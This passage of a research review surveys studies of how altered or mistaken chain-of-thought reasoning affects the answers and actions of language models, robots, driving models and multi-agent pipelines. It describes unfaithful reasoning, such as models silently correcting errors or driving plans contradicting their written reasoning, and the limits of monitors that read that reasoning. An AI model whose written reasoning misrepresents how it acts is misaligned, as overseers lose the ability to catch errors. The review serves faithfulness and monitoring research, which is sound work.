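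A model may also correct an error without mentioning it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write the opening of a solution with an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and inserted it into the thinking of four reasoning models. In one run, the mistake led the model to conclude in its thinking that the answer was $20, but it then gave the user the correct answer, $18. The three models based on DeepSeek-R1 silently corrected the mistake in 55% to 78% of the GSM8K runs and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected it openly in 42.7% of the runs and silently in 20.1%.

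Phan and colleagues used unpublished problems to test whether the models had memorised the answers, and hid the question to test whether they had ignored their written reasoning and solved the problem afresh. Silent recovery persisted in both cases. They also found a consistent difference between the models' internal activations in recovered and undisturbed runs. When they added this difference to a model's activations, the model got better at spotting mistakes. This suggests that in at least some silent recoveries the model detects the error, and may correct it internally without showing the correction in the text.

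### When a model can work the value out again

Gemma and Llama are small by current standards, and larger models resist errors better on school maths. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models, from Ministral 3B to GPT 5.2, the first steps of a GSM8K solution and asked them to finish it. When the steps included a false equation, such as 9 × 4 = 15, the small models lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy, and the loss shrank steeply with size. Size helped less when the units changed partway through, for example from minutes to seconds, and mid-sized models still lost more than 5%.

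Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, found what looks like the opposite. Each problem starts with four letters in four boxes and lists up to 24 swaps, and the model writes down the full arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one of these arrangements with a different but equally possible one. For example, the boxes should hold B, A, C, D, but the edited line reads C, A, B, D. If the next instruction is to swap boxes 1 and 4, a model that follows the edit writes D, A, B, C instead of the correct D, A, C, B.

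The largest model, Qwen3-14B, gave an answer that matched the edit in 97% to 100% of runs, depending on the version. Qwen3-0.6B did so in only 16% to 18%, because it usually lost track of the boxes and gave an answer that matched neither the edit nor the correct arrangement. None of the 25 models returned to the correct arrangement in more than 6% of runs.

Xin explains the difference between the two results by how much work a model must do to recover. The false equation contradicts numbers in the question, so a model can correct it with one new calculation. The false arrangement looks ordinary, and a model can detect it only by redoing every swap from the beginning. The models couldn't do that without writing out the steps. When they had to answer directly, even the capable ones scored no better than chance on problems with four or more swaps. Xin also turned off their thinking mode and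 had them continue in a fixed format, which left little room to start over.

So a model is safest from an error when it can easily recalculate the correct value from other information in the prompt. This would also explain why edits had little effect on Gemma's answers on GSM8K but changed them in long arithmetic. Greater size helps when it makes this recalculation possible. When it doesn't, a more capable model follows the wrong value more accurately. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that on seven of their eight tasks, written reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model, presumably because the larger model needed it less.

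### Larger reasoning models

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited the thinking itself, in nine reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They tried seven interventions at five points in each chain, including a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and a paraphrase of everything so far. They sampled eight continuations each time and counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five were correct.

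By that measure, most of the models recovered almost every time. Even after five wrong steps with some reasoning between them, the two strongest models kept more than 99% of their accuracy. Recovery depended far more on the model that continued the text than on the one that had started it. QwQ-32B recovered on 97% to 99% of problems, whichever of three models had written the beginning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered on 65% to 67%, even when QwQ-32B had written the beginning.

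Much of the recovery was visible in the written reasoning. After an intervention, the models expressed doubt more often, with phrases such as "Wait, that's not quite right", and returned to their normal tone within about five sentences. The paraphrase did the most damage, although it left the content correct. It removed the hedges and second thoughts from the existing text, and the models continued in the same assured style, often with much shorter reasoning and more wrong answers. Adding the word "Wait" after an intervention improved results by up to 20 percentage points when the inserted text was off the subject, but by less than one point after a wrong step.

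These results make it doubtful that Gemma's propagation rates apply to reasoning models that can check their work. But they do not cover hard tasks, because von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all nine models had solved. This filter is stricter than Jia and Mu's and removes the borderline problems on which Gemma propagated errors most often. An agent in ordinary use faces borderline problems as well as easier ones.

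The set-up probably also explains why Phan and colleagues got a different result, with R1 models that hardly ever corrected themselves openly. They used simple problems and put another model's text at the very beginning, before the model had any reasoning of its own to compare it with. Von Recum and colleagues also found early interventions more harmful than later ones, and they cite earlier work in which reasoning models struggled to recover from a misleading start.

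Recovery takes extra computing time. For most of the models, inserting a wrong step lengthened the reasoning by 9% to 32%, and inserting unrelated text lengthened it by over 50%. After almost any intervention, even a correct step from another model, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote about five times as much as before.

### Injected errors and a model's own

Jia and Mu acknowledge that models would not write most of these edits on their own. They argue that agents do receive wrong text from tool results, retrieved documents and other agents, and that an inserted error is a fair imitation of those cases. How the error is inserted still matters. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), models with three and eight billion parameters read chains that contained corrupted steps but ended with a line stating the correct answer. They got 95% and 98.7% right, respectively. A researcher who leaves such a line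 in place will conclude that the corrupted steps had no influence, when the model may just have copied the last line. Cutting the text after the edit avoids this problem.

Injected errors are a poor substitute for errors the model makes itself. Phan and colleagues found almost no silent recovery in ordinary GSM8K runs. Their 32-billion-parameter R1 model reached a wrong conclusion in its thinking in 5.5% of runs, and only about one in eleven of those runs ended with the right answer. One could object that natural errors occur on problems that are too hard for the model.

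*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) largely removes that objection by using problems that a model solved on some attempts and failed on others. A judge model located the first wrong step in each failed attempt, and Theron had the model continue from there. The four models, with 7 to 15 billion parameters, reached the right answer in only 3.0% to 21.4% of continuations. They also had to state their confidence after every step, and their average confidence at the first wrong step was between 95% and 99.9%.

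In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on injected errors would teach three small models to correct themselves on four-digit multiplication and miniature Sudokus. They inserted wrong steps into a fifth of the training solutions and followed each one with "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They trained the models to produce the admission and the correct step, but not the error.

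The models learned to catch injected errors very well. Wu and colleagues then gave them natural errors, made by versions of the same models trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the injected errors but only 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, it still recognised 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40%, and it sometimes flagged a mistake and then repeated it.

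The injected errors looked realistic, and the injector could produce exactly the same wrong line for at least 95% of the natural multiplication errors. But the injected errors occurred in different places. A random carrying error is usually in a sum that the model could have done correctly, so a second attempt exposes it, whereas a natural error occurs where the model's own calculation goes wrong, so a second attempt is likely to repeat it. If this explanation is right, fault injection into reasoning will generally overestimate how well an agent recovers from its own mistakes, even when the injected mistakes exactly match natural ones.

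Reinforcement learning works better, at least on injected errors. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) reports a test in which one digit was altered in each of 193 solutions. Models trained with reinforcement learning recovered in 43% to 53% of cases. When only continuations that never announced a correction are counted, the rate rose from 7.8% to between 40% and 46%, so the models had not merely learned to say "wait". Wu and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning works because the model practises on its own errors.

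How far a natural error has already spread also matters. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) describes cutting failed solutions by Qwen3-4B at ten points and restarting the model from each. The model's success rate was high when it restarted from early cuts, then fell sharply at later ones. A later cut in a failed solution leaves more bad reasoning in the prompt, whereas late injected errors did the least harm because most of the text before them was sound.

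### What a monitor can learn from the text

Developers hope to make models safer by having a second program, a monitor, read the chain of thought and raise an alarm if something is wrong. This is of little use when the model's answer doesn't depend on what it wrote. If a monitor had spotted every altered step in the GSM8K experiment, 96 of every 100 alarms would have been for runs that still ended correctly. A chain with no errors also guarantees little in such cases. Both limits apply to anything a reasoning model writes after it has settled on its answer.

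On the hard arithmetic task, about 65 of every 100 alarms would have been justified. But Jia and Mu point out that the model there follows the wrong step to its conclusion, so a monitor that reads the finished text acts too late. Xin is more hopeful, because on such tasks the text at least determines the answer. Both points can hold for an agent, since a program can delay a tool call until the monitor has read the reasoning, provided that the reasoning determines the call. However, the errors that models follow most reliably are also hard for a monitor to detect. The line "C, A, B, D" doesn't look suspicious, and a monitor would have to redo the swaps to detect the error.

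Even a cheap alarm can help if it is accurate enough. Theron replaced the model's stated confidence at a wrong step with 10%, without any hint of what was wrong. Compared with a stated confidence of 95%, this raised the share of correct answers by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. The same low figure at a correct step made models abandon sound reasoning. If a share p of a monitor's alarms concern real errors, each of those gains G points on average, and each false alarm loses L points, then the alarms pay off on balance when

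p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (G + L)

For Llama, G was 10.2 points and L was 13.0, so at least 56% of the alarms would have to be right. The threshold was 36% for Qwen2.5-7B, 45% for Phi-4 and 67% for Mistral-7B. The threshold would be lower for an agent about to make an irreversible payment, since a missed error there does more harm than a false alarm.

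## Whether actions follow altered reasoning

When an experimenter changes 1,480 euros to 1,430 in the invoice agent's reasoning and the agent pays 1,430, the action has followed the text. If the experimenter instead replaces the same line with random words and the agent pays 900 euros, the action still depends on the text, but nobody could have predicted 900 from the words.

Experimenters have to measure separately whether altered reasoning changes the action at all and whether the action changes in the direction the altered text describes. The second measurement matters most for correcting an agent. Developers of robots and self-driving cars often have a model write out its reasoning so that a person or program can fix mistakes before the machine moves, which works only if the action follows the correction.

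### Reasoning transplanted from another decision

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a maze drawn in text. The maze is a 9 × 9 grid with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal. At every step the model sees the whole grid, reasons at length, and moves one cell left, right, up or down. It has no record of earlier steps.

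The transplant test combined the prompt from one decision with the opening part of the reasoning from another, which had ended in a different move. For example, the model might see a grid where it had originally moved up, followed by reasoning from a decision where it had moved left. It then had to choose a move immediately. The test covered 396 mismatched pairs, with the borrowed reasoning cut off about 10%, 50% or 90% of the way through. At the 90% cut, the model's choice matched the borrowed reasoning in 68.9% of pairs, compared with 98.5% in control pairs where the prompt and reasoning agreed. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its move in only 5.8% of cases.

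The model had to choose immediately, so it could not first write that it was in a different cell from the one described. It might have recovered more often if it had continued reasoning, as larger reasoning models did when researchers let them continue from a wrong step.

At every cut, including the one at 10%, the model assigned an average probability of about 0.6 or more to the move from the borrowed reasoning. The result at 10% is puzzling because in ordinary runs the model assigned only 0.35 to its eventual move during the first tenth of the reasoning, and a short fragment shouldn't predict a move better in the wrong prompt than in its own. Perhaps many of the pairs came from decisions that settled unusually early. Given this discrepancy, the result from the late cut is safer to rely on.

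In the ordinary runs, Okcu and colleagues asked the model for an immediate move at up to 80 points in each piece of reasoning. The preferred move typically stopped changing 49% of the way through, and the model then wrote a median of 524 more tokens. Scalena and colleagues had found the same pattern in answers to questions. This pattern suggests but does not establish that the second half of the reasoning is commentary on a decision already made.

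That conclusion can hold for ordinary runs without contradicting the transplant result. A move counts as settled if it never changed again in that run, which an experimenter can establish only afterwards. In those runs the model was reading its own unaltered text, and different text might still have changed the move. A late transplant also replaces the first half of the reasoning, where the original decision formed, so it leaves no settled decision to overturn.

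Okcu and colleagues tested this more directly by leaving the model's own reasoning in place and adding one sentence claiming that another look at the grid showed its second-choice move was correct. When the model's eventual move had a probability below 70%, it switched to the suggested move every time. At 95% or above, it still switched in 62.5% of cases, although most decisions have settled by the time the model is that confident. A neutral sentence changed the move in only 9.6% of cases. So an error injected into the later reasoning can change the action, even though that reasoning may change nothing in an ordinary run.

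### Knowing about the wall and walking into it

An agent can also choose wrongly even when the information it needs is correct. In three of the decisions that Okcu and colleagues examined, the model walked into a wall, although it correctly said that the way was blocked when asked separately.

To measure such mismatches more generally, they estimated two things. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, gave a probability for each position the model might "believe" it was in, and for whether it had the key and the door was open. A second calculation inferred from the model's moves how much it valued each state. The belief–action gap is the expected value that the chosen move gives up:

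gap = max E[g(a′)] − E[g(a)]

Here a is the chosen move, a′ ranges over all four moves, g is the inferred value of the state a move leads to, and E averages over the states the model might believe it is in. In the worked example, moving right has an expected value of 2.47 and moving up has 3.95, so choosing right leaves a gap of 1.48.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after reasoning. The probe's accuracy at finding the model's exact cell in unfamiliar states fell from 34.8% before reasoning to 13.1% afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make the move more consistent with the belief without making the belief more precise.

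The measure is shaky, though. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two cases, so the two gaps may not be on the same scale.

The model's answers to direct questions are easier to interpret. Its preferred move changed from good to bad 161 times during reasoning. In 66 of these cases, the model correctly answered all six questions about its current situation both before and after the change. A monitor that checks only whether an agent has its facts right would miss errors like these.

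### A wrong reason in a household task

*Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) tested whether an agent would follow wrong reasoning presented as its own. The tests used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as cleaning a spoon and putting it on the dining table. In each of 400 decisions, the model Qwen3-8B had to choose between an expert's next action and an alternative. The researchers inserted a plausible but wrong rationale for the alternative, as if the model had already written it, and let the model write only its final choice.

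They compared the original model with a version trained on similar pairs. During training, this version wrote its own reasoning and earned its main reward for choosing the expert's action, regardless of the reasoning.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choice, own reasoning | 45.00% | 86.50% |
| Correct choice, no reasoning | 46.25% | 80.75% |
| Correct choice, wrong rationale | 2.25% | 50.75% |
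| Followed the wrong rationale | 81.75% | 28.25% |

Training made the model much better at the task, so the drop from 81.75% to 28.25% may not be entirely due to learned resistance to bad reasoning. Before training, the model often chose wrongly even without being given a wrong rationale. The researchers build their pairs by sampling the alternative from the untrained model, so the wrong rationale probably often argued for what that model would have done anyway.

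A fairer comparison is the share of correct choices that the wrong rationale eliminated. Before training, accuracy fell from 45% to 2.25%, a loss of 95% of the correct choices. After training, it fell from 86.5% to 50.75%, a loss of 41%. Training helped, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model learned to discount bad rationales or just got better at identifying the right action.

The untrained model did slightly better without its own reasoning than with it, yet it followed an inserted rationale four times out of five. An experimenter who only removed the reasoning would have concluded that the action didn't depend on it, because removal tests only whether the model needs its reasoning. Testing whether wrong reasoning can mislead the model requires inserting some.

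### Two tests of the same robot

Two research teams reached different conclusions about DeepThinkVLA, a model with 2.9 billion parameters that controls a simulated robot arm. As a vision-language-action model, it turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It writes a few sentences of reasoning, issues ten small movements, and then repeats the process with new camera images.

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) swapped the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning or both. For example, "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 episodes per condition on ten tabletop tasks and counted a success only if the robot did the original task.

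| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The robot's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong object names | 76.5% |
| Wrong object names | The robot's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object names | Correct, inserted by the researchers | 59.3% |

Restoring correct reasoning under a corrupted instruction raised the robot's success rate from 11.5% to 59.3%, with gains on all ten tasks. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that it would bring the robot within 5 to 15 percentage points of its normal performance, but the robot remained 38 points below. Part of the gap may come from the instruction's own influence on the movements. The conflict between the instruction and the reasoning, or the way the reasoning was inserted, may also have contributed.

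The experiments did not include a corrupted instruction with no reasoning, so some of the gain may come from removing wrong reasoning rather than supplying correct reasoning. The swap also keeps the instruction's verb, so "Turn on the cream cheese box" still contains a clue that the task involves turning something on.

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) left the instruction correct and changed only the robot's reasoning. The robot succeeded in 86% of 100 episodes with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with none. When they inverted one kind of claim, such as replacing "grasp" with "release", it succeeded in 87% to 91% of episodes. None of these rates differed statistically significantly from the rate with its own reasoning.

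The edits affected the robot's movements. Depending on the edit, the gripper command differed from the original run in 18.6% to 26.7% of the edited steps. That range probably overstates the text's direct influence, because a slight change in the arm's path may itself change later commands. No edit detectably changed how close the gripper came to the target. Swapping "grasp" and "release" changed the gripper command less often than gibberish did.

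Karnik and colleagues also checked whether the robot's actions matched its written reasoning in ordinary runs. After the robot wrote that it would grasp or release something, its fingers moved the right way in 9.0% of cases, the wrong way in 14.9%, and not noticeably in 76.1%. The cases without noticeable movement may be weaker evidence of a mismatch, because a robot that is still approaching a bowl can plan to grasp it without closing its fingers yet. The wrong movements are harder to explain. When the robot wrote that it would release something, its gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

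These results conflict less than they seem to. When the instruction is intact, the robot can take the goal from it and bypass bad reasoning. Trinh and colleagues also swapped names in the reasoning on three other sets of tasks, where the scene reveals more of the goal. Success fell by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on those sets, compared with 19.3 on the main set in the same series of runs, for an average drop of about 8 points across all four. Karnik and colleagues' confidence interval for the effect of altered object names runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 7. If their 100 episodes had a similar mix of tasks, the two studies disagree only slightly.

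The two studies also corrupted different parts of the reasoning. Trinh and colleagues tried seven kinds of corruption, and swapping object names did the most damage. Most of Karnik and colleagues' edits concerned grasping, positions or the next movement. DeepThinkVLA may use its reasoning mainly to pick out an object and hardly at all to control its gripper.

### Reasoning and planning in self-driving cars

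Driving models provide the clearest evidence that a model's written reasoning can have little effect on its actions. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained models on records of human driving to write reasoning and then plan the next three seconds. When they replaced the decision in one model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, its planning score fell from 92.56 to 92.39. A model trained without camera images or reasoning scored 92.92. But a model trained without the text that lists the car's speed, recent path and navigation goal scored 54.56.

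They then mirrored the sideways part of the recent path, so that a drift to the left looked like a drift to the right. In every case they inspected by hand, the reasoning still described the correct manoeuvre while the plan went the other way, so a passenger reading the reasoning would have been falsely reassured.

However, this test gave the reasoning little chance to matter, because a car's speed and recent path largely determine where it will be three seconds later. The researchers also replaced only the decision and left the rest of the reasoning unchanged.

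*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, found a much stronger effect. Its model chose navigation commands with an F1 score of 72.14%, a measure that counts both missed and mistaken commands. The score fell to 11.84% with reasoning that didn't fit the scene, and to 16.80% when the researchers changed only the directions in the model's own reasoning.

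Yet when the same model had to draw a path to a target, the unsuitable reasoning raised its average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. A command such as "turn left" may already appear in the reasoning, so the model can copy it, but it has to work out the exact points of a path from the image. If so, reasoning that helps determine the model's commands may have little influence on its paths.

Agreement between reasoning and action is a poor guide to whether the meaning of the reasoning influences the action. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied ORION, a driving model whose reasoning agreed with its driving in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation. They took reasoning that had accompanied braking and inserted it throughout another run, which shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in three seconds by an average of 0.437 metres. The same words in random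 order shortened it by 0.429 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated, by 0.846 metres. A manually written instruction to accelerate made the car brake. ORION's reasoning therefore affects its driving, but apparently not through its meaning.

Comparing many models can mislead in a similar way. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found no correlation between how well ten driving models answered questions about cause and effect in a scene and how accurately they planned. But with only ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

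NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 had lower agreement scores than ORION in many situations, but it responded to the meaning of inserted text. On an empty road, Nguyen and colleagues inserted reasoning about a pedestrian, which shortened the distance the model planned to travel in two seconds by 0.346 metres. Text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.083 metres. When they repeatedly inserted false reports of another vehicle during a continuous drive, the car was 20.1 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. As a control, they used the same procedure to insert the model's own reasoning, and its predictions did not change.

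They treat these effect sizes as an upper bound because Alpamayo was trained on real roads, and in an unfamiliar simulator it may have relied less on its cameras and more on the text.

Karnik and colleagues used simulations reconstructed from real drives to test whether Alpamayo 1.5 would also respond to useful corrections. They trained a separate model to predict whether partly written reasoning would turn out correct, and used it to steer the rest of the reasoning. The share of correct reasoning rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. On 300 difficult clips, the collision rate fell from 15.33% to 10.67%.

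They chose those clips because the uncorrected model strayed far from the human driver's path on them, so some improvement on a second attempt could be luck. But collisions on the same clips stayed at 15.33% when they instead chose the best of four pieces of reasoning that the model wrote unaided, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Over all 888 clips, collisions fell only from 16.22% to 15.32%, which was not statistically significant.

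### Why some actions follow the text

Training accounts for at least part of the split. Lin and colleagues measured how much more probable the right navigation command became when the model could read its reasoning instead of meaningless padding. They used the average difference in log probability:

c = log p(command | reasoning) − log p(command | padding)

For a model trained always to reason before deciding, c was 1.81, so the reasoning made the right command about six times as probable (e^1.81 ≈ 6.1). For another model, trained to decide first in half of its examples and to reason first in the other half, c was only 0.31 when it reasoned first in the test, a factor of about 1.4. The two models performed almost equally well, with F1 scores of 72.14% and 71.71%, even though they depended on their reasoning to very different degrees.

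Reinforcement learning can strengthen the link between reasoning and actions, but probably only if the reward depends on that link. Alpamayo 1.5, whose developers had used reinforcement learning to make its actions agree with its reasoning, responded to inserted text three to five times as strongly as the older Alpamayo R1. Nguyen and colleagues credit this training, though version 1.5 also had a stronger base model and more data. Song and colleagues rewarded accurate position, accurate speed and a required format, all of which a model can achieve while ignoring its reasoning. Their training did not restore the link.

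*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 driving scenes. The planned paths often improved even where a human judge found the reasoning no better, or worse.

The models' architectures may matter too. ORION compresses its reasoning into a single planning token, which could preserve traces of particular words but lose the meaning of the sentences. Alpamayo's path planner, by contrast, can use the whole text. But no experiment has changed this component alone, so the explanation remains a guess.

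A model's other inputs also affect whether it follows altered reasoning, but they don't fully determine it. DeepThinkVLA had a correct instruction in Karnik and colleagues' tests, and Song and colleagues' models had the car's speed and path, so both could act well without the reasoning. But gpt-oss-20b was given the entire maze and usually followed the borrowed text anyway. It typically needed well over a thousand tokens of reasoning to choose a move, and the experiment allowed it none. Correct information in the prompt protects an agent only if the agent has learned to use it and has enough computation to do so.

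The result also depended on what the experimenters scored. DeepThinkVLA's task score stayed the same while many of its individual movements changed. For an agent that deletes files or sends payments, a single changed action may matter more than the average score.

Researchers disagree about how closely actions should follow reasoning. Foutter and colleagues distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision. In their strictest definition, the camera images can influence the action only through the written reasoning. They trained a driving model for consistency between its visual input, written reasoning and actions, and found it 1.6 times as responsive to rare, artificially altered scenes as a leading model. They acknowledge that a model could pass all such consistency checks and still choose its action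 through a process other than the one it wrote down.

A model that met the strict definition would follow every error in its reasoning as well as every correction. Lin and colleagues instead recommend having the model decide first and explain afterwards. This order raised the navigation score from 72.14% to 74.50%. It also prevents a corrupted explanation from affecting the decision it explains, though a corrected explanation can't affect that decision either. The protection may last for only one step, because the explanation usually stays in an agent's prompt, where the model reads it before choosing its next action.

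## Errors passed between stages and between agents

A single agent usually has the user's request and everything it has read in one prompt. Developers often split a task among several agents instead, each with its own prompt and job. The next agent may then have only the previous agent's message to work from. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces errors through 95 failed runs. They commonly follow a short path in which one agent forms a wrong belief, sends it to another, and an agent then acts on it.

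Suppose one agent reads the printer's invoice, a second checks the amount against the owner's limit, and a third pays. The first agent writes 1,430 euros instead of 1,480. The third cannot find the mistake if it receives only the line "printer, 1,430 euros, approved", but it can correct the amount if it also receives the invoice. Researchers use the term "re-derivability" for how well a stage can work out what it needs from the original task, without relying on the previous stage's message.

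### Keeping the answer or the working

The idea comes from research on the memory of a single agent. In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026) used simple arithmetic problems, such as totaling a bill for 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each. Kwon led the model to use $27 as the total for the pens, so it calculated a bill of $55 instead of $46. Only a short note carried over to the next session, where Kwon told the model which part was wrong but not the right answer.

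A model could recalculate the bill if the note contained the quantities and prices. If the note contained only "the total is $55", the correction was useless, and a frontier model failed just as a model with eight billion parameters did. Kwon describes the chance of recovery with a rough product:

recovery ≈ share of the source that survives × chance of finding it × ability to recompute from it

Kwon intends this as a guide to the pattern, not a fitted formula. It implies that a stronger model helps most when part of the source survives. In Kwon's arithmetic tests, the stronger model had no advantage when the source was complete or entirely gone, but had one of up to 46 percentage points when part of the source remained.

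Some models declined to answer when they had only the bare total, which is the safe response. But when a mandatory field required an answer, they entered the wrong total 72% to 100% of the time, though they never did so with an empty memory. A payment tool has a mandatory field for the amount, so an agent with a bad note is in much the same position.

### Showing later stages the problem again

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, varied how many stages of a pipeline could re-derive the answer from the original problem. The pipeline solved arithmetic word problems in four stages: extract the facts, set up the calculation, compute, and format the answer. In the strict version, each stage after the first sees only the previous stage's output. They inserted a false intermediate step and a line giving a wrong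 answer into the first stage's output. They then showed the original problem to none, one, two or all three of the later stages, starting with the second stage, which receives the false message.

They ran 120 problems from a version of GSM8K with larger numbers on four open models. For every condition they also ran the same pipeline without the fault. Dividing accuracy with the fault by accuracy without it gives the share of performance that survives, which they call retention. For Qwen3-14B, the strict pipeline solved 56.7% of the problems without the fault and had a retention of 0.368:

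0.567 × 0.368 ≈ 0.21

When all three later stages saw the problem, both numbers were higher:

0.867 × 0.692 ≈ 0.60

So accuracy with the fault rose from about 21% to 60%. The other models also improved.

| Model | Strict: no fault → fault | Problem shown to all later stages: no fault → fault | One direct call, no fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7% → 20.8% | 86.7% → 60.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2% → 20.0% | 80.8% → 57.5% | 81.7% |
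| Phi-4 | 83.3% → 19.2% | 82.5% → 58.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0% → 13.3% | 38.3% → 36.7% | 51.7% |

Not all of this improvement is recovery from the fault. Seeing the problem again raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 39.2 points with the fault, but also by 30.0 points without it, and chance could explain the difference. The result is clearer for Phi-4, whose accuracy rose by 39.2 points with the fault and changed by less than one point without it. Bu and colleagues also tested a three-stage pipeline (understand, solve, answer), where showing Qwen3-14B the problem again added 43.3 points with the fault and none without it.

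To test whether a longer prompt helps by itself, they replaced words of the problem with blanks. The models evidently needed the content. With every word blanked, Qwen3-14B solved 19.2% of the faulty runs, about the same as in the strict pipeline. It solved 37.5% with half the words visible and 60.0% with all of them. Phi-4's accuracy was 18.3% with the fully blanked prompt and 58.3% with the readable one, even though the blanked prompt was slightly longer in tokens.

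Most of the gain came from giving the problem again to just one stage. For Qwen3-14B, this raised accuracy with the fault from 20.8% to 53.3%. Accuracy was 60.0% when two or three stages received the problem. The set-up stage receives the false message directly. If it can rebuild the calculation from the problem, it passes on a correct message, and the later stages have little to repair. Repeating the problem added about 60 tokens per problem to a pipeline that used about 918.

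With the fault present, adding a second stage produced eight more correct answers out of 120, twice the largest difference Bu and colleagues saw between repeated runs. Retention, which is accuracy with the fault divided by accuracy without it, still fell from 0.762 to 0.692, because accuracy without the fault rose by a larger proportion, from 70.0% to 86.7%. Their conclusion that the remaining stages "buy nothing" is therefore true only of retention.

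### Why one call can beat four

Even without a fault, the strict pipeline, in which later stages cannot see the original problem, did worse than a single direct call on three of the four models. The gap was 27 points on Qwen3-14B. Splitting the work can lose information, because later stages cannot look up a detail that the first stage omits. When the later stages could see the problem, the fault-free pipeline matched the direct call on every model except Llama. The three-stage pipeline roughly matched the direct call even under strict visibility.

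Common agent frameworks are less strict than this, so Bu and colleagues also gave each stage the outputs of all earlier stages. Without the fault, this raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy to 78.3%. With the fault, the history didn't help once the later stages could see the problem, and it lowered Llama's accuracy by 7.5 points. The history contained the stages' messages but not the problem, and its first message was the corrupted one.

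Several choices limit how far these results generalize. Bu and colleagues used one kind of fault at the first stage for the main comparison, and they disabled thinking in all the models, so none could reason at length before answering. They also gave the later stages a confusing prompt, which stated that the original problem was unavailable and then included it. They fixed their analysis plan on the day the results came in, after seeing all four accuracy curves, so the tests confirm a direction the team already knew. They acknowledge that this isn't preregistration.

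Llama is an exception. Its strict pipeline failed four problems in five even without the fault, so there were few correct answers for the fault to change, and Bu and colleagues detected no drop in accuracy. With the problem visible, Llama retained 0.957 of its undisturbed accuracy, but that accuracy was only 38.3%.

### A checker needs the source too

An obvious remedy is to add an agent that reviews the others' work. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) added an "Inspector" that corrects messages, and also let agents challenge each other's outputs. Together, these recovered up to 96.4% of the performance lost to a faulty agent. But the Inspector could read the conversation so far, and Bu and colleagues suspected that this access accounted for much of the recovery.

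In their own pipeline, an inspector that couldn't see the problem changed none of the 120 answers on either Qwen model. When the inspector could see the problem, accuracy on Qwen3-14B rose from 20.8% to 81.7%, close to the 83.3% of one direct call. An inspector that ignored the pipeline and solved the problem itself would score about the same. In undisturbed runs, the inspector that couldn't see the problem cut Phi-4's accuracy from 82.5% to 63.3%, presumably by "correcting" answers that were right.

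*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) studies checks in a pipeline that writes financial reports. A Researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an Analyst calculates changes, a Writer turns them into prose, and a Reviewer looks for inconsistencies. Only the Researcher sees the filings. In one case, the cost of goods sold was changed from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The Analyst used the false figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, and the Writer attributed the increase to supply chain disruptions, which made the false number seem plausible. GPT-4o, auditing without the filings, flagged 72.0% of 346 such errors right after they were inserted and 50.9% in the final report.

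Without checks, 60.7% of the errors survived to the end. When a program compared the figures with reference values only after the last agent had finished, 58.4% survived. When the same program ran after every handoff and passed on corrections, 16.2% survived. Singh and Pawar attribute this difference to timing alone. But their final check could only report errors, since no later agent could correct them, so it had little chance to lower the survival rate. A final check that could send the report back for correction might do much better.

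Their handoff checks also show how badly the independence assumption can fail. The three checks missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the errors. If their misses were independent, then

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.11

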